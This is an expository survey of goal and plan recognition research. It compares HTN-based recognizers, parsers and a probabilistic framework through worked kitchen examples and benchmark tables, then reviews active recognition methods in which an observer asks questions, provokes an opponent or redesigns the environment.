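Suppose the flatmate hears the woman fill and boil the kettle twice, then pour water into a cup and into a hot-water bottle. A parser using the grammar accepts these as the steps of two interleaved plans. An HTN planner rejects them, because in the domain model the first pour uses up the hot water. But an HTN planner also can't add actions that no method includes, so it would never generate the wasteful plan in which she pours a cup on the way to filling a bottle. Ramírez and Geffner's planner could generate that plan, and could penalize it only for its higher cost.

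Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018), were the first to do recognition with an unmodified HTN planner. They wanted a more expressive model than STRIPS. Unlike a STRIPS model, an HTN can require an actor to perform one action exactly as often as another, however many times that is. But recognition with unrestricted HTNs is undecidable, meaning that no program is guaranteed to finish with the right answer on every problem.

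### Building the observations into the hierarchy

A goal in this method is one or more top-level tasks. A cook might have the single task of making pasta, or the tasks of making pasta and making sauce with no fixed order between them, in which case the planner can interleave their steps. The designer lists the possible goals, and the compilation then changes the HTN in four ways:

1. It adds a new task at the very top, with one method for each goal. The planner's first decision is therefore which goal to assume.
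2. It adds a copy of each observed action. As in Ramírez and Geffner's compilation, each copy produces a fact that the next copy requires, which keeps the observations in order.
3. It changes the methods so that they can lead to the copies. Without this step the planner could never use them, because it can only use actions that some method mentions.
4. It adds a final action that requires the last observation's fact. HTN problems have tasks to complete but no goal state, so the compilation needs this action to make sure that the plan includes every observation.

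For the flatmate who heard the kettle filling and then water going into a cup, the main changes are:

```
Tasks to complete: ANY-GOAL, then check

ANY-GOAL     → TEA  or  COFFEE  or  BOTTLE
FILL-KETTLE  → fill-kettle  or  fill-kettle (copy)
POUR-CUP     → pour-cup     or  pour-cup (copy)

fill-kettle (copy)  also needs heard-0, and replaces it with heard-1
pour-cup (copy)     also needs heard-1, and replaces it with heard-2
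check               needs heard-2
```

The fact heard-0 is true at the start. The methods for heating water now call for FILL-KETTLE, and those for tea and coffee call for POUR-CUP. The planner can choose TEA, use both copies, add the boiling and the tea bag that the flatmate didn't hear, and finish with the check. It can do the same for COFFEE. If it chooses BOTTLE, no method leads to pouring a cup, so heard-2 never becomes true and the planner has to go back and try another goal.

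The method allows for missed observations by keeping the original actions available, so they can come before, between or after the copies. If the observer is sure of having seen everything so far, the compilation adds the last observation's fact to the preconditions of all the original actions, so the plan must begin with exactly the observed sequence. Höller and colleagues proved that the solutions of the compiled problem are exactly the plans for the listed goals that fit the observations.

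One run of the planner handles any number of goals, whereas the cost-difference method needs two runs per goal. But that one run returns only one goal. The flatmate would get either tea or coffee as the answer, depending on which plan the planner found first, and he would not learn that the other goal fits equally well.

### Emergencies and three-course meals

Höller and colleagues tested the method with their planner PANDA in two domains. The first, Monroe, is a disaster-relief domain that Blaylock and Allen built for recognition research. It has ten kinds of goal, such as clearing a fallen tree from a road, but the recognizer must also identify the road, person or place involved, which gives thousands of possible answers. In the second domain, a cook prepares a main dish, with or without a starter and a dessert. There are over 1,000 possible menus, and the steps of one of the meals can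 be ordered in more than 2 × 10³⁷ ways.

They took 100 plans from each domain and ran the planner on every possible length of observed prefix, from nothing to the whole plan.

| | Monroe | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Average plan length | 10.7 actions | 36.7 actions |
| Problems solved, all actions seen | 84% | 99% |
| Median time | 43 s | 3.7 s |
| Problems solved, 20% of observations missing | 61% | 85% |
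| Median time | 49 s | under 4 s |

The planner had 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for Monroe with missing observations. Monroe takes longer despite its shorter plans because it has so many people, places and objects, and PANDA begins by *grounding* the model, writing out a separate version of each action and method for every combination of objects it could apply to.

Among the Monroe problems it solved, the recognizer usually identified the kind of goal after a short prefix but often got the details wrong. Most of these errors came from one goal, providing heat for a person. The actor restores electricity and turns on the heating wherever that person is, but no action mentions the person. If several people are in the same place, even a perfect observer can't tell which of them the actor wants to help. The method is adequate for planning, so a designer who borrows a planning model for recognition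 could easily miss the problem. Without this goal, the recognizer identified the full goal nearly as well as its kind.

When the recognizer had seen few or no actions, it tended to answer that the actor was setting up a shelter. Höller and colleagues suspect this is because plans for a shelter are easy to find. Its apparent success on shelter problems from the start is therefore partly luck. In the kitchen problems, the recognizer also had to guess whether the cook would make a dessert, because the actions for the starter and main dish can't reveal this.

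*Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) compared this recognizer with Kantharaju and colleagues' search-based version of ELEXIR and with RAGeR, which matches observations to stored cases by analogy. The table gives their F-scores in Monroe and in the game Minecraft, where the actor was trying to obtain food.

| Observations | Höller and colleagues | ELEXIR with search | RAGeR |
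|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, actions as planned | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Minecraft, actions as carried out | 0.727 | 0.852 | 0.806 |
| The same, with 25% of actions removed | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.814 |
| Monroe, actions as planned | 0.880 | 0.916 | 0.408 |
| The same, with 25% of actions removed | 0.274 | 0.228 | 0.406 |

In Minecraft, the HTN recognizer performed perfectly when given the actions exactly as the actor had planned them. It did worse when the actor moved around in the game, where a player who walks past an item picks it up automatically and so skips a step that the HTN requires. The experiment used the version of the compilation that assumes no observations are missing, so the drop shows the effect of making that assumption when it is false. The version that allows for missed observations might have done much better.

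Neither version allows for a false observation. When the experimenters randomly replaced 25% of the objects in the Monroe actions, the HTN recognizer's F-score fell to 0.028, which is worse than guessing. An action applied to the wrong type of object matches nothing in the hierarchy.

### Parsing upward from the observed actions

*Parsing-based Approaches for Verification and Recognition of Hierarchical Plans* (Barták, Maillard and Cardoso, 2019) uses the same kind of model without a planner. Its recognizer looks for a task that decomposes into the shortest plan beginning with the observed actions. *Parsing-Based Recognition of Hierarchical Plans Using the Grammar Constraint* (Pantůčková, Ondrčková and Barták, 2023) describes how it works. The parser starts with the observed actions and looks for methods whose subtasks are all present. If the order and the preconditions are right, it adds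 the parent task and tries to build further tasks from it. It stops when some task covers every observation. If none does, it lengthens the plan by one action, tries every action that could come next, and starts building again.

Suppose an observer sees a truck drive to a package, pick it up and drive on to another location. The parser can build three small tasks from these actions, but no single task that covers them all. It then tries a fourth action, which might be driving back, driving somewhere else or dropping the package. Dropping the package completes an unloading task, and together the four tasks make up a delivery.

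Nobody had to list delivery as a possible goal, because the parser needs only the domain and the objects in it. Pantůčková and colleagues count this as an advantage over compilation. But without a list of goals, the parser cannot identify which tasks people pursue for their own sake. If the flatmate hears the kettle fill and then boil, the task HEAT accounts for both sounds, so the parser stops there and reports that the woman is heating water. Kautz's End events and the compilation's list of goals both prevent this kind of answer.

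The parser's other weakness is that the number of continuations it has to try grows exponentially with the number of remaining actions. Pantůčková and colleagues reduced this number by first ignoring preconditions and effects, which turns the HTN into a context-free grammar. The parser then tries only the actions that the grammar allows after the observed prefix. In a package-transport domain, this cut the average number of actions tried on solved problems from 605 to 43.

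In *Using Earley Parser for Recognizing Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans* (2023), Pantůčková and Barták went further and used the grammar to guide the whole search. An Earley parser works from the top down and records how much of each rule it has matched. After the truck's first three actions, the rule for a delivery has only its unloading step left, so for that rule the parser looks for an action that can unload a package and doesn't try driving back. Once it has found a complete tree, it checks the preconditions and other constraints that it ignored during the search.

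Pantůčková and Barták compared all three parsers with the PANDA recognizer, allowing 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved.

| Domain | Original parser | Parser with pruning | Earley parser | PANDA recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | 0 | 165 | 247 | 342 |
| Satellites | 98 | 129 | 141 | 141 |
| Package transport | 13 | 23 | 266 | 43 |
| Stacking blocks | 1 | 2 | 49 | 68 |

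The Earley parser solved all 266 transport problems in the test. It was also faster than PANDA on the satellite problems and on the smaller problems in Monroe and the blocks domain, because it fills in objects only as needed instead of grounding the problem first. PANDA did better when many actions were still to come. In Monroe it found plans with up to 21 actions remaining, while the Earley parser managed at most 10.

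The choice of problems favoured the parsers because the observer always saw at least the first two thirds of the plan. An observer who wants to help or intervene usually needs an answer sooner, when many more actions are left to guess. A problem also counted as solved if the recognizer found any task that fitted, so the table doesn't show how often that task was the actor's real goal.

The Earley parser also works with fewer kinds of plan. It requires every method to fix the order of its steps, whereas the original parser allowed steps in any order. It also assumes that the observer has missed nothing in the prefix. Pantůčková and Barták point out that 24 of the 33 domains in a 2020 planning competition had fully ordered methods, but the ordering restriction still excludes the cook who prepares noodles and sauce at the same time.

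### A probability for each goal

A planner that returns only the goal with the lowest-cost explanation can also return the wrong goal, because it doesn't compare that cost with the cost of the best plan for the same goal. Suppose the lowest-cost plan for goal A costs 4 but doesn't fit the observations, and the lowest-cost plan that does fit costs 5. Goal B has a single plan, which costs 6 and fits. The planner chooses A, even though an actor who wanted A would have wasted some effort and an actor who wanted B would have wasted none. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) give an example of this form in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* and conclude, by the same reasoning as the cost difference, that B may well be the better answer.

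Their framework computes a probability for each goal from a model of how an actor with that goal would produce the observations. The model has three stages:

1. **The actor chooses methods.** For a task X, the probability of choosing method m is proportional to exp(−β · c(m)), where c(m) is a cost such as the number of subtasks. Simpler methods are therefore more likely.
2. **The actor chooses an order.** At each step, she picks at random from the actions whose earlier steps are done and whose preconditions hold. If there are three such actions, each has a probability of 1/3.
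3. **The observer sees part of the result.** She may have carried out any number of the plan's actions so far, and the observer may have missed some of them. This stage gives the probability of the observation sequence after averaging over how far she might have got.

The weight of one way of pursuing the goal is the product of the three probabilities. The likelihood P(O | G) is the total weight of the ways that fit the observations, divided by the total weight of all the ways that work.

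We can do the whole calculation for the kitchen example. Suppose the flatmate can now hear everything and has so far heard the woman fill the kettle and boil it. Assume that the kettle and the pan are equally likely, and that she is equally likely to have done any number of the plan's actions.

| Goal | Uses the kettle | Fills and boils it first | Has done exactly two actions | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
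| Tea | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Coffee | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Hot-water bottle | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

With equal priors, the hot-water bottle has a posterior of 0.71. If she wanted a drink, she could have put the tea bag or the coffee in the cup at either of the first two steps, but she didn't. The bottle also has a shorter plan, so stopping after exactly two actions is a little more likely. Zhang and colleagues report that people also prefer goals that need fewer further actions.

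Real problems have far too many plans for this. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each total with the weight of a single plan, which they get from an HTN planner. For each goal, the planner solves Höller and colleagues' compiled problem to find a plan that fits the observations, and then solves the original problem to find an unconstrained plan. The likelihood is roughly

P(O | G) ≈ weight of the plan that fits, including stage 3 / weight of the unconstrained plan, without stage 3.

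Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

The planner looks for the lowest-cost plan, which isn't always the most probable one. All the tea plans have a cost of 4, for example, but in this model putting the bag in first has a probability of 1/2 and the order the flatmate heard has a probability of 1/4. The posterior for the bottle therefore depends on how the planner breaks ties. It is 0.56 if the planner's unconstrained plans for tea and coffee put the ingredient in first. If they follow the order he heard, it is 0.38, and the bottle is barely ahead.

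Two planner runs for each of 1,000 menus would also take too long. Zhang and colleagues run the planner on the combined problem, remove the goal it finds, and repeat until they have five goals or run out of time. They compute probabilities only for the goals found, so a goal the planner doesn't reach gets no probability.

### The margin over the earlier recognizer

They tested the framework in the same two domains. The table shows how often each method was correct in the kitchen domain when the observer saw every action in the prefix. The last column shows the results with a likelihood based only on the difference in cost between the two plans, instead of the three-stage likelihood.

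| Share of plan seen | Höller and colleagues' one answer | Three-stage model, first choice | Three-stage model, first three | Cost only, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 56.0% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 98.9% |

Comparing first choices is fairer than using the first three, which Zhang and colleagues emphasize, because three guesses will be right more often than one. On first choices, the new framework was 11.4 percentage points ahead of the earlier recognizer 40% of the way through the plan and 11.2 points behind at 80%. When the observer missed 20% of the actions, the two were about equal in the first half of the plan, and the framework was 20 points behind at 80%. The framework also took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 for the earlier recognizer.

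The two right-hand columns are better evidence for the three-stage model, because both methods rank the same five goals. Early in the plan, the true goal is in the model's top three considerably more often than in the other method's. This is also when an observer most needs a ranking, since on average almost five goals still fit the observations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results later in the plan to the test plans being cost-optimal, which suits cost-based methods. But Höller and colleagues created the kitchen plans with a planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans, and they warned that some might be suboptimal. The weaker results may also come partly from relying on one arbitrary plan per goal, as in the tea example.

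In Monroe, with 10% of the plan visible, the framework's first three choices included the true goal 65% of the time, while the earlier recognizer's single answer was right 30% of the time. With 20% visible, the figures were 90% and 65%, and from 30% onward both were 100%. This again compares three guesses with one, and Zhang and colleagues left out the problems that took the earlier recognizer more than 500 seconds.

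Zhang and colleagues also looked at actions that don't belong to the actor's plan. In one kitchen problem, the cook is making spaghetti carbonara, and the earlier recognizer identifies this correctly. When they added a single observation of milk going into a second pan, it inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. When the extra observation was of spaghetti going into a third pan, it returned no explanation. In their framework, a planner could insert the extra action into the carbonara plan, which would lower the plan's probability. However, they did not demonstrate this solution because they had no HTN planner that could insert actions.

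### How new the combination is

Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as the first planning-based one to combine hierarchy with probability. The claim depends on the qualifier "planning-based", because PHATT had already given probabilities to goals in a hierarchical library. In the 1999 model behind PHATT, the actor chooses methods and then picks at random from a pending set, which is very close to the first two stages of Zhang and colleagues' framework. They acknowledge this in their discussion of related work, where they name PHATT and SLIM and say that such systems informed their model.

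The framework is new in using preconditions to decide which actions are available, in representing uncertainty about how far the actor has got, and in using a planner to supply the plans. Pynadath and Wellman's traffic grammar had already linked probabilities to a changing state, though without a planner. But the framework gives up PHATT's sum over every explanation and relies instead on one pair of plans for each goal.

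Two of their other claims are too strong. They call Höller and colleagues' recognizer the only existing one that works directly on HTNs, which overlooks the parsers that Barták and others had been developing since 2019. They also believe theirs is the first hierarchical framework that can handle actions unrelated to the goal. But the 1999 model could treat an astronaut's idle glance at the thermometer as a separate task, and Yappr's designers could let any action count as a goal. Inserting stray actions into a plan handles them differently, without requiring the designer to decide in advance how likely each kind is.

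## The claim that the observer is static, and earlier observers that intervened

The recognizers described so far interpret whatever observations reach them. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), Zhang and colleagues review the library-based and planner-based methods and object that all prior works implicitly assume a static observer, "unable to change its state to improve its goal recognition capability". The observer's state here includes its position and the direction of its sensors, so it determines what the observer can perceive next.

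The kitchen example shows what a static observer loses. After the flatmate hears the kettle filling and water going into a cup, he gives tea a probability of 0.625 and coffee 0.375. If he guesses tea, he will be wrong three times in eight. A better planner or a larger library wouldn't help, because both drinks explain the sounds equally well. Suppose the kitchen has a camera that he can turn. If he leaves it pointing at the kettle, it will only confirm what he has already heard, but if he turns it to the shelf before the woman gets there, he will see whether she takes the tea or the coffee. He could also ask her. A static observer does neither, even when both are possible.

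### Checking the claim against the survey

Zhang and colleagues make their claim right after citing Masters and Vered's 2021 survey, which supports it only indirectly. Masters and Vered identify 20 assumptions in model-based goal recognition, but they apply the word "static" to the environment. A fixed maze is static, while a road network is dynamic because it can change independently of the actor. Their assumptions about the observer concern other matters, such as whether it shares the actor's model of the world and whether it makes mistakes. Their table comparing published systems has 17 columns, for properties such as noisy observations and changing goals, but none for whether the observer can act.

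That gap is weak evidence for the claim. Masters and Vered chose assumptions that regular contributors to the field had mentioned explicitly, so their list would omit any assumption that nobody thought to mention. But they also single out active goal recognition as an exception, in which the observer can intervene directly in the actor's world. Shvo and McIlraith (2020) had formalized it the year before in *Active Goal Recognition*. Masters and Vered's table also includes papers on redesigning the environment to make goals easier to recognize. Zhang and colleagues themselves discuss earlier work on active recognition in the next part of their paper.

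Masters and Vered left out methods that use plan libraries, so their survey can't support a claim about those methods, which include most of the earlier counterexamples. Between 2011 and 2018, researchers extended PHATT and SBR so that the observer could question or provoke the actor. In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012), Lisý, Píbil and colleagues model an observer that changes its own state to see more, an intrusion detection system that can switch between three settings, each better at detecting some of an attacker's actions than others.

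Taken literally, the claim about "all prior works" is false, but it fairly describes the main line of work in both families, from Kautz's theory to the HTN compilations. Even the 1999 model behind PHATT, which allowed for the system's own actions, used them only to help the actor.

An observer might have three powers. It can change what it perceives, as when it turns a camera. It can question or provoke the actor. It can also change the environment so that actors with different goals have to behave differently. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on the first power, which is also central to the two formal accounts of active recognition from 2019 and 2020. Most of the older systems questioned or provoked the actor, or changed the environment.

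### When to interrupt with a question

*Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) gives the observer a rule for deciding when to ask, since asking too often is a nuisance and never asking may mean learning the plan too late. The observer has a deadline after which knowing the plan is no longer useful. It uses SBR to find the plans that fit the observations, and makes two estimates from past episodes.

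One estimate is how long it will take to rule out every plan but one. In the paper's example from simulated soccer, the observer sees a player take up a certain position at times 34, 35 and 36, and settles on a single plan at time 50. The waits were 16, 15 and 14 steps, or 15 on average. This raises the expected wait, which the observer had recorded from eight earlier episodes, from 12.92 steps to 13.15. The other estimate is how probable each plan is, based on how often it was correct in the same circumstances. If one of two remaining plans was correct 20 times and the other 5 times, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

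The designer sets a threshold for how probable a plan must be before the observer relies on it. There are then four cases:

| | A plan reaches the threshold | No plan reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Observer expects to know in time | Don't ask | Waiting is reasonable but risky |
| Observer expects to know too late | Act on the most probable plan | Ask |

Suppose the flatmate wants to get the milk out before the woman finishes pouring, and his threshold is 0.8. He should ask, because the probability of tea is only 0.625 and he doesn't expect to learn more in time.

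Fagundes and colleagues ran a simulation in which one expected wait fluctuated for the first six episodes and then stayed near 21 steps. This shows that the observer can learn a stable average when the actor behaves consistently. They didn't test whether the rule for asking questions leads to fewer or better-timed interruptions.

### Choosing what to ask

*Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the observer may ask questions repeatedly, and looks for the most useful ones. One test domain is VirtualLabs, a program in which students carry out simulated chemistry experiments. In one exercise, students have to find out which of four substances react with each other. A student who mixes A and B may be about to test every pair or to put all four in one flask. Students also explore and make mistakes. After seven actions, PHATT produced an average of 11,759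 explanations.

The observer asks the student about a single plan within an explanation, discards the explanations that her answer rules out, and asks again. It doesn't ask her to describe her whole plan because that would take a long time and invite errors. It also doesn't ask whether one complete explanation is right, because the answer would almost always be "no" and thousands of other explanations would remain.

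The difficulty is that many of the plans are unfinished. Suppose the flatmate asks the woman whether she is making tea with the kettle. If she says no, he can discard every explanation that includes tea made with the kettle. He has to keep those that include tea but leave the heating undecided, because she may use the pan. If she says yes, he has to keep those undecided explanations as well, since the tea in them may turn out to be made with the kettle. Mirsky and colleagues therefore use this rule:

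- After a "no", remove each explanation containing a plan that is the same as the one in the question or a more detailed version of it.
- After a "yes", remove each explanation in which no plan could develop into the same finished plan as the one in the question.

They proved that this never removes a correct explanation, provided that PHATT's list was complete to begin with and the answers are true.

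The observer can use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, to choose a question. For explanations with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Eight equally probable explanations have an entropy of 3 bits. Asking about a plan that appears in four of them leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, provided the answer separates those four from the rest. Asking about a plan that appears in only one leaves an average of 2.46 bits, because the answer will probably be "no". The average is the same for a plan that appears in seven, so asking about the most probable plan can be just as uninformative.

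Mirsky and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing. The table shows the average number of questions each method required, after seven observed actions, before no further question could remove an explanation.

| How the observer chooses the plan to ask about | Artificial domain | VirtualLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected entropy | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| Most probable plan | 21.0 | 18.9 |
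| A plan from the most probable explanation | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| At random | 28.7 | 27.8 |

Entropy's clearest advantage was in the first five questions, which matter most because users are unlikely to want to answer eighteen questions about seven actions. The process usually ended with a single explanation in VirtualLabs, but in the artificial domain about 30% of the original explanations remained because no question could separate them.

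The VirtualLabs results come from 35 recorded sessions in which experts had labelled the correct explanation. The experiment therefore shows how far correct answers would narrow the list, but not whether students would answer correctly. A student who is guessing may not know which strategy she is following. The journal version, *Sequential plan recognition* (2018), adds a complexity analysis and tests of how a domain's features affect the method's running time.

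### Provoking a reaction

An opponent has no reason to answer queries honestly. In 2010 Kabanza and colleagues, working on real-time strategy games, proposed provoking the opponent into actions that would reveal its goal. Shvo and McIlraith count this proposal and the work on queries among the closest forerunners of their own observer.

The following year, the same group described a recognizer of this kind in more detail in *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions* (Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues, 2011). The recognizer generates explanations much as PHATT does, but represents each plan as a *finite state machine*. This is a set of states, each with its own actions, and a set of events that move the actor from one state to another. The observer can cause some of those events, for example by sending a few soldiers towards the opponent's mine. An opponent building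 up an economy would defend the mine, while one preparing an attack might ignore the soldiers.

For each event it could cause, the observer simulates how the opponent would react under each explanation and computes the expected change in entropy. It picks the event expected to reduce uncertainty the most. If the current uncertainty and the expected reduction are both large enough, it uses a planner to find a way to cause the event. Otherwise it waits, because a badly chosen provocation can make the opponent's intentions harder to recognize.

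Bisson and colleagues ran 500 scenarios in which the opponent pursued two of five behaviours that began very similarly. The provoking observer gave the correct goals an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for PHATT, and identified them earlier by about 20% of the plan. Provocation sometimes raised the probability of a wrong explanation at first, though later observations usually corrected this.

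The gain is large, but the conditions were favourable, since the domain was artificial and the opponent was a script. A human player might recognise the soldiers as a provocation and react in a way that no state machine in the library describes. The method also considers only the opponent's immediate reaction, and Bisson and colleagues acknowledge that provoking an opponent may make the observer vulnerable.

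### Redesigning the environment in advance

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, avoid dealing with the actor at all. They change the environment beforehand so that anyone acting in it will reveal their goal early. Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, where travellers can move up, left or right. This layout fits the numbers they give:

```
1  .  .  .  2
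.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

Both gates are six steps from the entrance S. A traveller who walks straight up is on a shortest route to both, and can take four steps before having to turn. Keren and colleagues call this number the *worst-case distinctiveness* of the environment. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for more than one goal. A lower value is better, despite the name.

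A single barrier just above the entrance reduces this number from 4 to 0. Travellers now have to step left or right at once, and both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues require these distances to stay the same, so that nobody has to walk further for the observer's sake. Among the designs that lower the number as far as possible, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions.

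To find the worst case for a pair of goals, they give a planner a problem with two travellers, one for each gate. Each step the travellers take together counts as slightly less than a full step, so the plan with the lowest total keeps them together as long as possible. The reduction has to be too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport, anything below 1/6 of a step is safe. The program then looks for actions to remove, and it needs to consider only those on the two paths it has just found, because removing any other action would leave both paths, and therefore the worst case, unchanged.

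They tested this on problems based on Ramírez and Geffner's four domains, with 30 minutes for each problem:

| Domain | Search completed | Worst case reduced | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 95% | 21% | 3.45 steps |
| Navigation with keys | 85% | 47% | 3.36 steps |
| Package delivery | 86% | 14% | 3.46 steps |
| Spelling with blocks | 63% | 9% | 1 step |

In one navigation problem with keys, a redesign that removed one move reduced the worst case from 4 to 0. But in most problems the program found no improvement that left every goal as easy to reach as before. The guarantee also holds only if actors follow optimal plans and the observer sees everything, so a traveller who steps left to look at a shop window would mislead the observer.

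In a sense, this method doesn't contradict the criticism of the static observer. Somebody improves the observer's chances before the actor arrives, but once the actor starts moving, the observer only watches.

### Intervening while the actor moves

In 2021 Gall, Ruml and Keren, in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, moved the redesign to while the actor is already acting. In their example, a toddler runs across a playground toward either the sand pit or a tall slide that is dangerous for her. A designer could have built a wall between the two. Without one, her caregiver can step into her path, so that she has to go left or right and reveal where she is heading.

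Gall and colleagues found that worst-case distinctiveness is a poor guide for such an observer. Suppose there are three goals, and an intervention makes one of them recognizable at the first step. If the other two still share a long path, the worst case doesn't change, so the measure doesn't reflect the improvement. The worst case can also mislead when it is rare. In the airport example, each gate has 15 shortest routes, and only one goes straight up for four steps. If travellers choose among the routes at random, they take an average of only 1.33 steps before revealing their gate.

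Expected values also have a weakness, because they ignore how much time is left once the observer knows the goal. In Gall and colleagues' example, goal A is three steps away and goal C is four. An actor heading for A is equally likely to reveal this after one step or only on arrival, so on average the observer recognizes the goal after 2/3 of the journey. For C the average is 1/2. One intervention would reduce the average for A to 1/3, and another would reduce the average for C to 1/4. Each saves one step on average, but the observer should deal with A first because an actor heading for A may get there before the observer has recognized the goal. Gall and colleagues therefore measure the share of the plan that the actor has completed by the time the observer recognizes the goal, though their method accepts other measures.

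The observer and the actor take turns. Before each of its turns, the observer searches a tree of possible futures:

1. It considers each intervention that wouldn't make any remaining goal more costly to reach.
2. For each one, it considers every action the actor might take next. The probability of an action under a given goal is the share of optimal plans for that goal that begin with it. In the airport, 10 of the 15 shortest routes to either gate begin with a step up, so that step has a probability of 2/3.
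3. It continues until only one goal remains, then chooses the intervention with the best expected result.

By counting plans this way, Gall and colleagues avoid a weakness of the cost-difference formula, which compares only the optimal plan of each kind. The search also accounts for travel time. A barrier just above the entrance would be best, but if the observer can't get there before the traveller, it should block a cell further up.

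After the actor moves, the observer updates its probabilities and searches again, so it can respond to what the actor has done. An earlier method, Amos-Binks and Cardona-Rivera's goal elicitation planning, instead commits the observer to a plan of interventions in advance.

Gall and colleagues proposed the method as an optimal baseline. They tested only its running time and did not measure how much sooner an observer would recognize goals in practice. On small grids, running time grew exponentially with search depth, which depends mainly on the distance to the second-furthest goal. They tested depths of up to five steps and concluded that the algorithm is impractical for large domains.

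### The case for a passive observer

An observer that only watches has advantages. It can work from a recording, even when the actor can no longer be questioned. It needs no time or equipment for interventions. It also doesn't disturb anyone, whereas each of the eighteen questions in VirtualLabs would interrupt a student who is trying to learn. Fagundes and colleagues point out that people may answer slowly, and may ignore questions that come too often. An adversary could also make use of the messages.

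The biggest drawback of intervening is that the observer loses the keyhole assumption, since the actor may notice a question, or a barrier that appears just in front of her, and change what she does. Gall and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the actor picks another optimal route and doesn't plan around future interventions. That is plausible for a toddler, but much less so for a burglar. If the actor responds strategically, her behaviour after an intervention may be a worse guide to her goal than her behaviour before it.

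Lisý and colleagues drop the keyhole assumption and treat recognition as a game. The attacker chooses a plan and the observer chooses a detector setting at each step, without either seeing the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the plan's value divided by one plus the number of actions the observer correctly detects. A plan with a value of 86 therefore gives a payoff of about 29 if the observer detects two of its actions. Each side chooses a strategy, possibly randomized, such that neither could do better by changing only its own.

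This changes how the observer interprets the evidence. In one of Lisý and colleagues' examples, plans A, B and C are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the actor, and the observations alone give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recognizer would choose C. Their observer rules out C because a rational actor would never choose a plan worth 7 over one worth 9. It then chooses B, which is more probable than A.

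They tested the method on a simplified computer network with over 150,000 possible attack plans. It did significantly better than keeping the detector on one setting or changing it at random, and it ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs. However, the same algorithm had picked the five test attacks as good choices for a rational attacker, and the method did worst on the attack it considered least likely of the five. An observer that relies on the actor's rationality needs to know what each plan is worth to her, and can make serious mistakes if it gets those values wrong.

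An observer whose actions change only what it perceives can often keep the keyhole assumption. For example, the flatmate can keep it if he turns the camera without the woman noticing.

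## Shvo and McIlraith's observer that senses to rule out goals

Shvo and McIlraith designed their 2020 observer to learn more without disturbing the actor. It moves around and looks at things but leaves alone whatever the actor needs, unlike the earlier systems that questioned or provoked the actor.

Their main example is a police chase. A terrorist has attacked the centre of a city and is trying to leave by plane, train or bus. The police have fixed cameras and a drone, but only enough officers for one roadblock, so they have to work out where he is going before they set it up.

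### Two agents in one model

The actor and the observer share one set of facts about the world, but each has its own actions and its own description of the initial state. The actor is usually assumed to know everything that matters for its goal. The observer may know much less, so its description can fit many states. The set of those states is its *belief state*.

The observer's actions are either world-changing, such as flying the drone to the zoo, or sensing, such as checking whether the terrorist is at the zoo. Sensing actions do not change the world, but they remove from the belief state every state that conflicts with the result. The drone has to be at the zoo before it can sense anything there.

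The last part of the problem is the observer's *contingent plan*, in which later steps can depend on what earlier sensing revealed. Carrying it out produces an observation sequence, which is then used for ordinary goal recognition. The solution is the set of goals for which at least one optimal plan fits the observations, as in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method. By this definition, police who send the drone to a useless place and rule out none of the three goals have still solved the problem. Narrowing the set to one goal, or ruling out a particular goal, is a separate aim that the observer's plan should serve.

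That aim is hard to give to a planner because it concerns what the observer knows. The police want to know whether the terrorist is heading for the airport. A planner given the goal of having him at the airport could achieve it by flying him there in a helicopter, which is Shvo and McIlraith's example of what to avoid.

### Planning one test at a time

Their algorithm avoids the general problem by planning one small *test* at a time. A test is a sensing action together with the conditions that must hold first, such as having the drone in position.

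1. For each candidate goal, the observer finds landmarks, the facts that must become true in every plan for that goal.
2. It keeps the landmarks that the fewest goals share.
3. For each of these, it adds an imaginary action to its own model. The action requires the landmark and produces a new fact called *done*.
4. It asks a planner for a way to make *done* true. Because it doesn't know whether the landmark holds, the plan has to include getting into position and sensing.
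5. It carries out the plan and adds the result to its observations.
6. It runs an ordinary goal recognizer, using the actor's actions and initial state, and keeps the goals that the recognizer returns.

The observer can repeat these steps whenever it gets a new observation. In the city, the library is on the way to the airport but not on any optimal route to either station, so the planner might send the drone there. If the drone finds the terrorist, the airport is the only possible goal left, and the police can put their roadblock at the zoo, further along the same route. If it doesn't find him, *done* stays false. Shvo and McIlraith accept such *weak plans*, which succeed under at least one possible result.

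If the landmark is a tea bag in the cup, the imaginary action would let the flatmate make *done* true by putting one there himself. To prevent this, the algorithm removes every observer action that would make a landmark for any candidate goal true or false. Shvo and McIlraith call this rule minimally disruptive to the actor, but it still allows some interference. A full kettle isn't a landmark for any of the three goals, so the flatmate could empty the kettle the woman has just filled if doing so helped with a test.

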